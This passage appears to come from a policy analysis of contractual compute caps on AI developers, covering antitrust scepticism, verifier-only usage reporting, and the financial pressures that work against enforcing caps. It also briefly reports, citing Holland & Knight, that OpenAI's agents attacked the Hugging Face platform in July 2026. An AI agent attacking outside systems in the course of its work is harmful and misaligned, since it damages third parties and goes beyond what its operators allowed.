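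Officials were sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Companies can also ask the division to review a planned agreement and state whether it intends to challenge it. A statement that it does not would reassure the parties about the government, but private plaintiffs could still sue. Existing guidance on sharing cybersecurity information does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development. On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

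If the licensor competes with the customer, the hourly totals in the illustrative notice clause should go only to the verifier. The licensor should be told only that the customer has passed an agreed percentage or is suspected of a breach.

### Would the parties enforce a cap that costs them money?

There are reasons to expect the parties to uphold the covenant. A licensor that competes with the customer gains from every hour the machines are off, and a minimum purchase can protect the provider's income. AI companies have also accepted costly interruptions for safety. Holland & Knight describe how OpenAI paused part of its training and slowed other development after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But OpenAI made that decision itself and could reverse it at any time, so the episode is weak evidence that it would let someone else keep its machines off.

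The financial pressure against complying with a compute cap is enormous. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure, had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Many of its customers can leave at short notice. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. A developer in that position would press hard for an exception if a cap delayed its next model.

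Companies also often leave contractual rights unused. Either side could have ended the Lambda contract, but neither had given notice by November, and Anthropic said it had no current plans to. Microsoft and OpenAI replaced their earlier compute cap when it no longer suited them. These cases suggest that companies will put the business relationship first if enforcement requires a new decision each time. They don't prove that a provider would ignore a breach, since nobody in them had promised an outsider to act.

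A cap is therefore more likely to hold if the machines stop automatically and the parties only have to decide whether to restart them. The licensor could still sell its consent to a restart, so a cap that the public relies on needs the independent agent described in the previous section.
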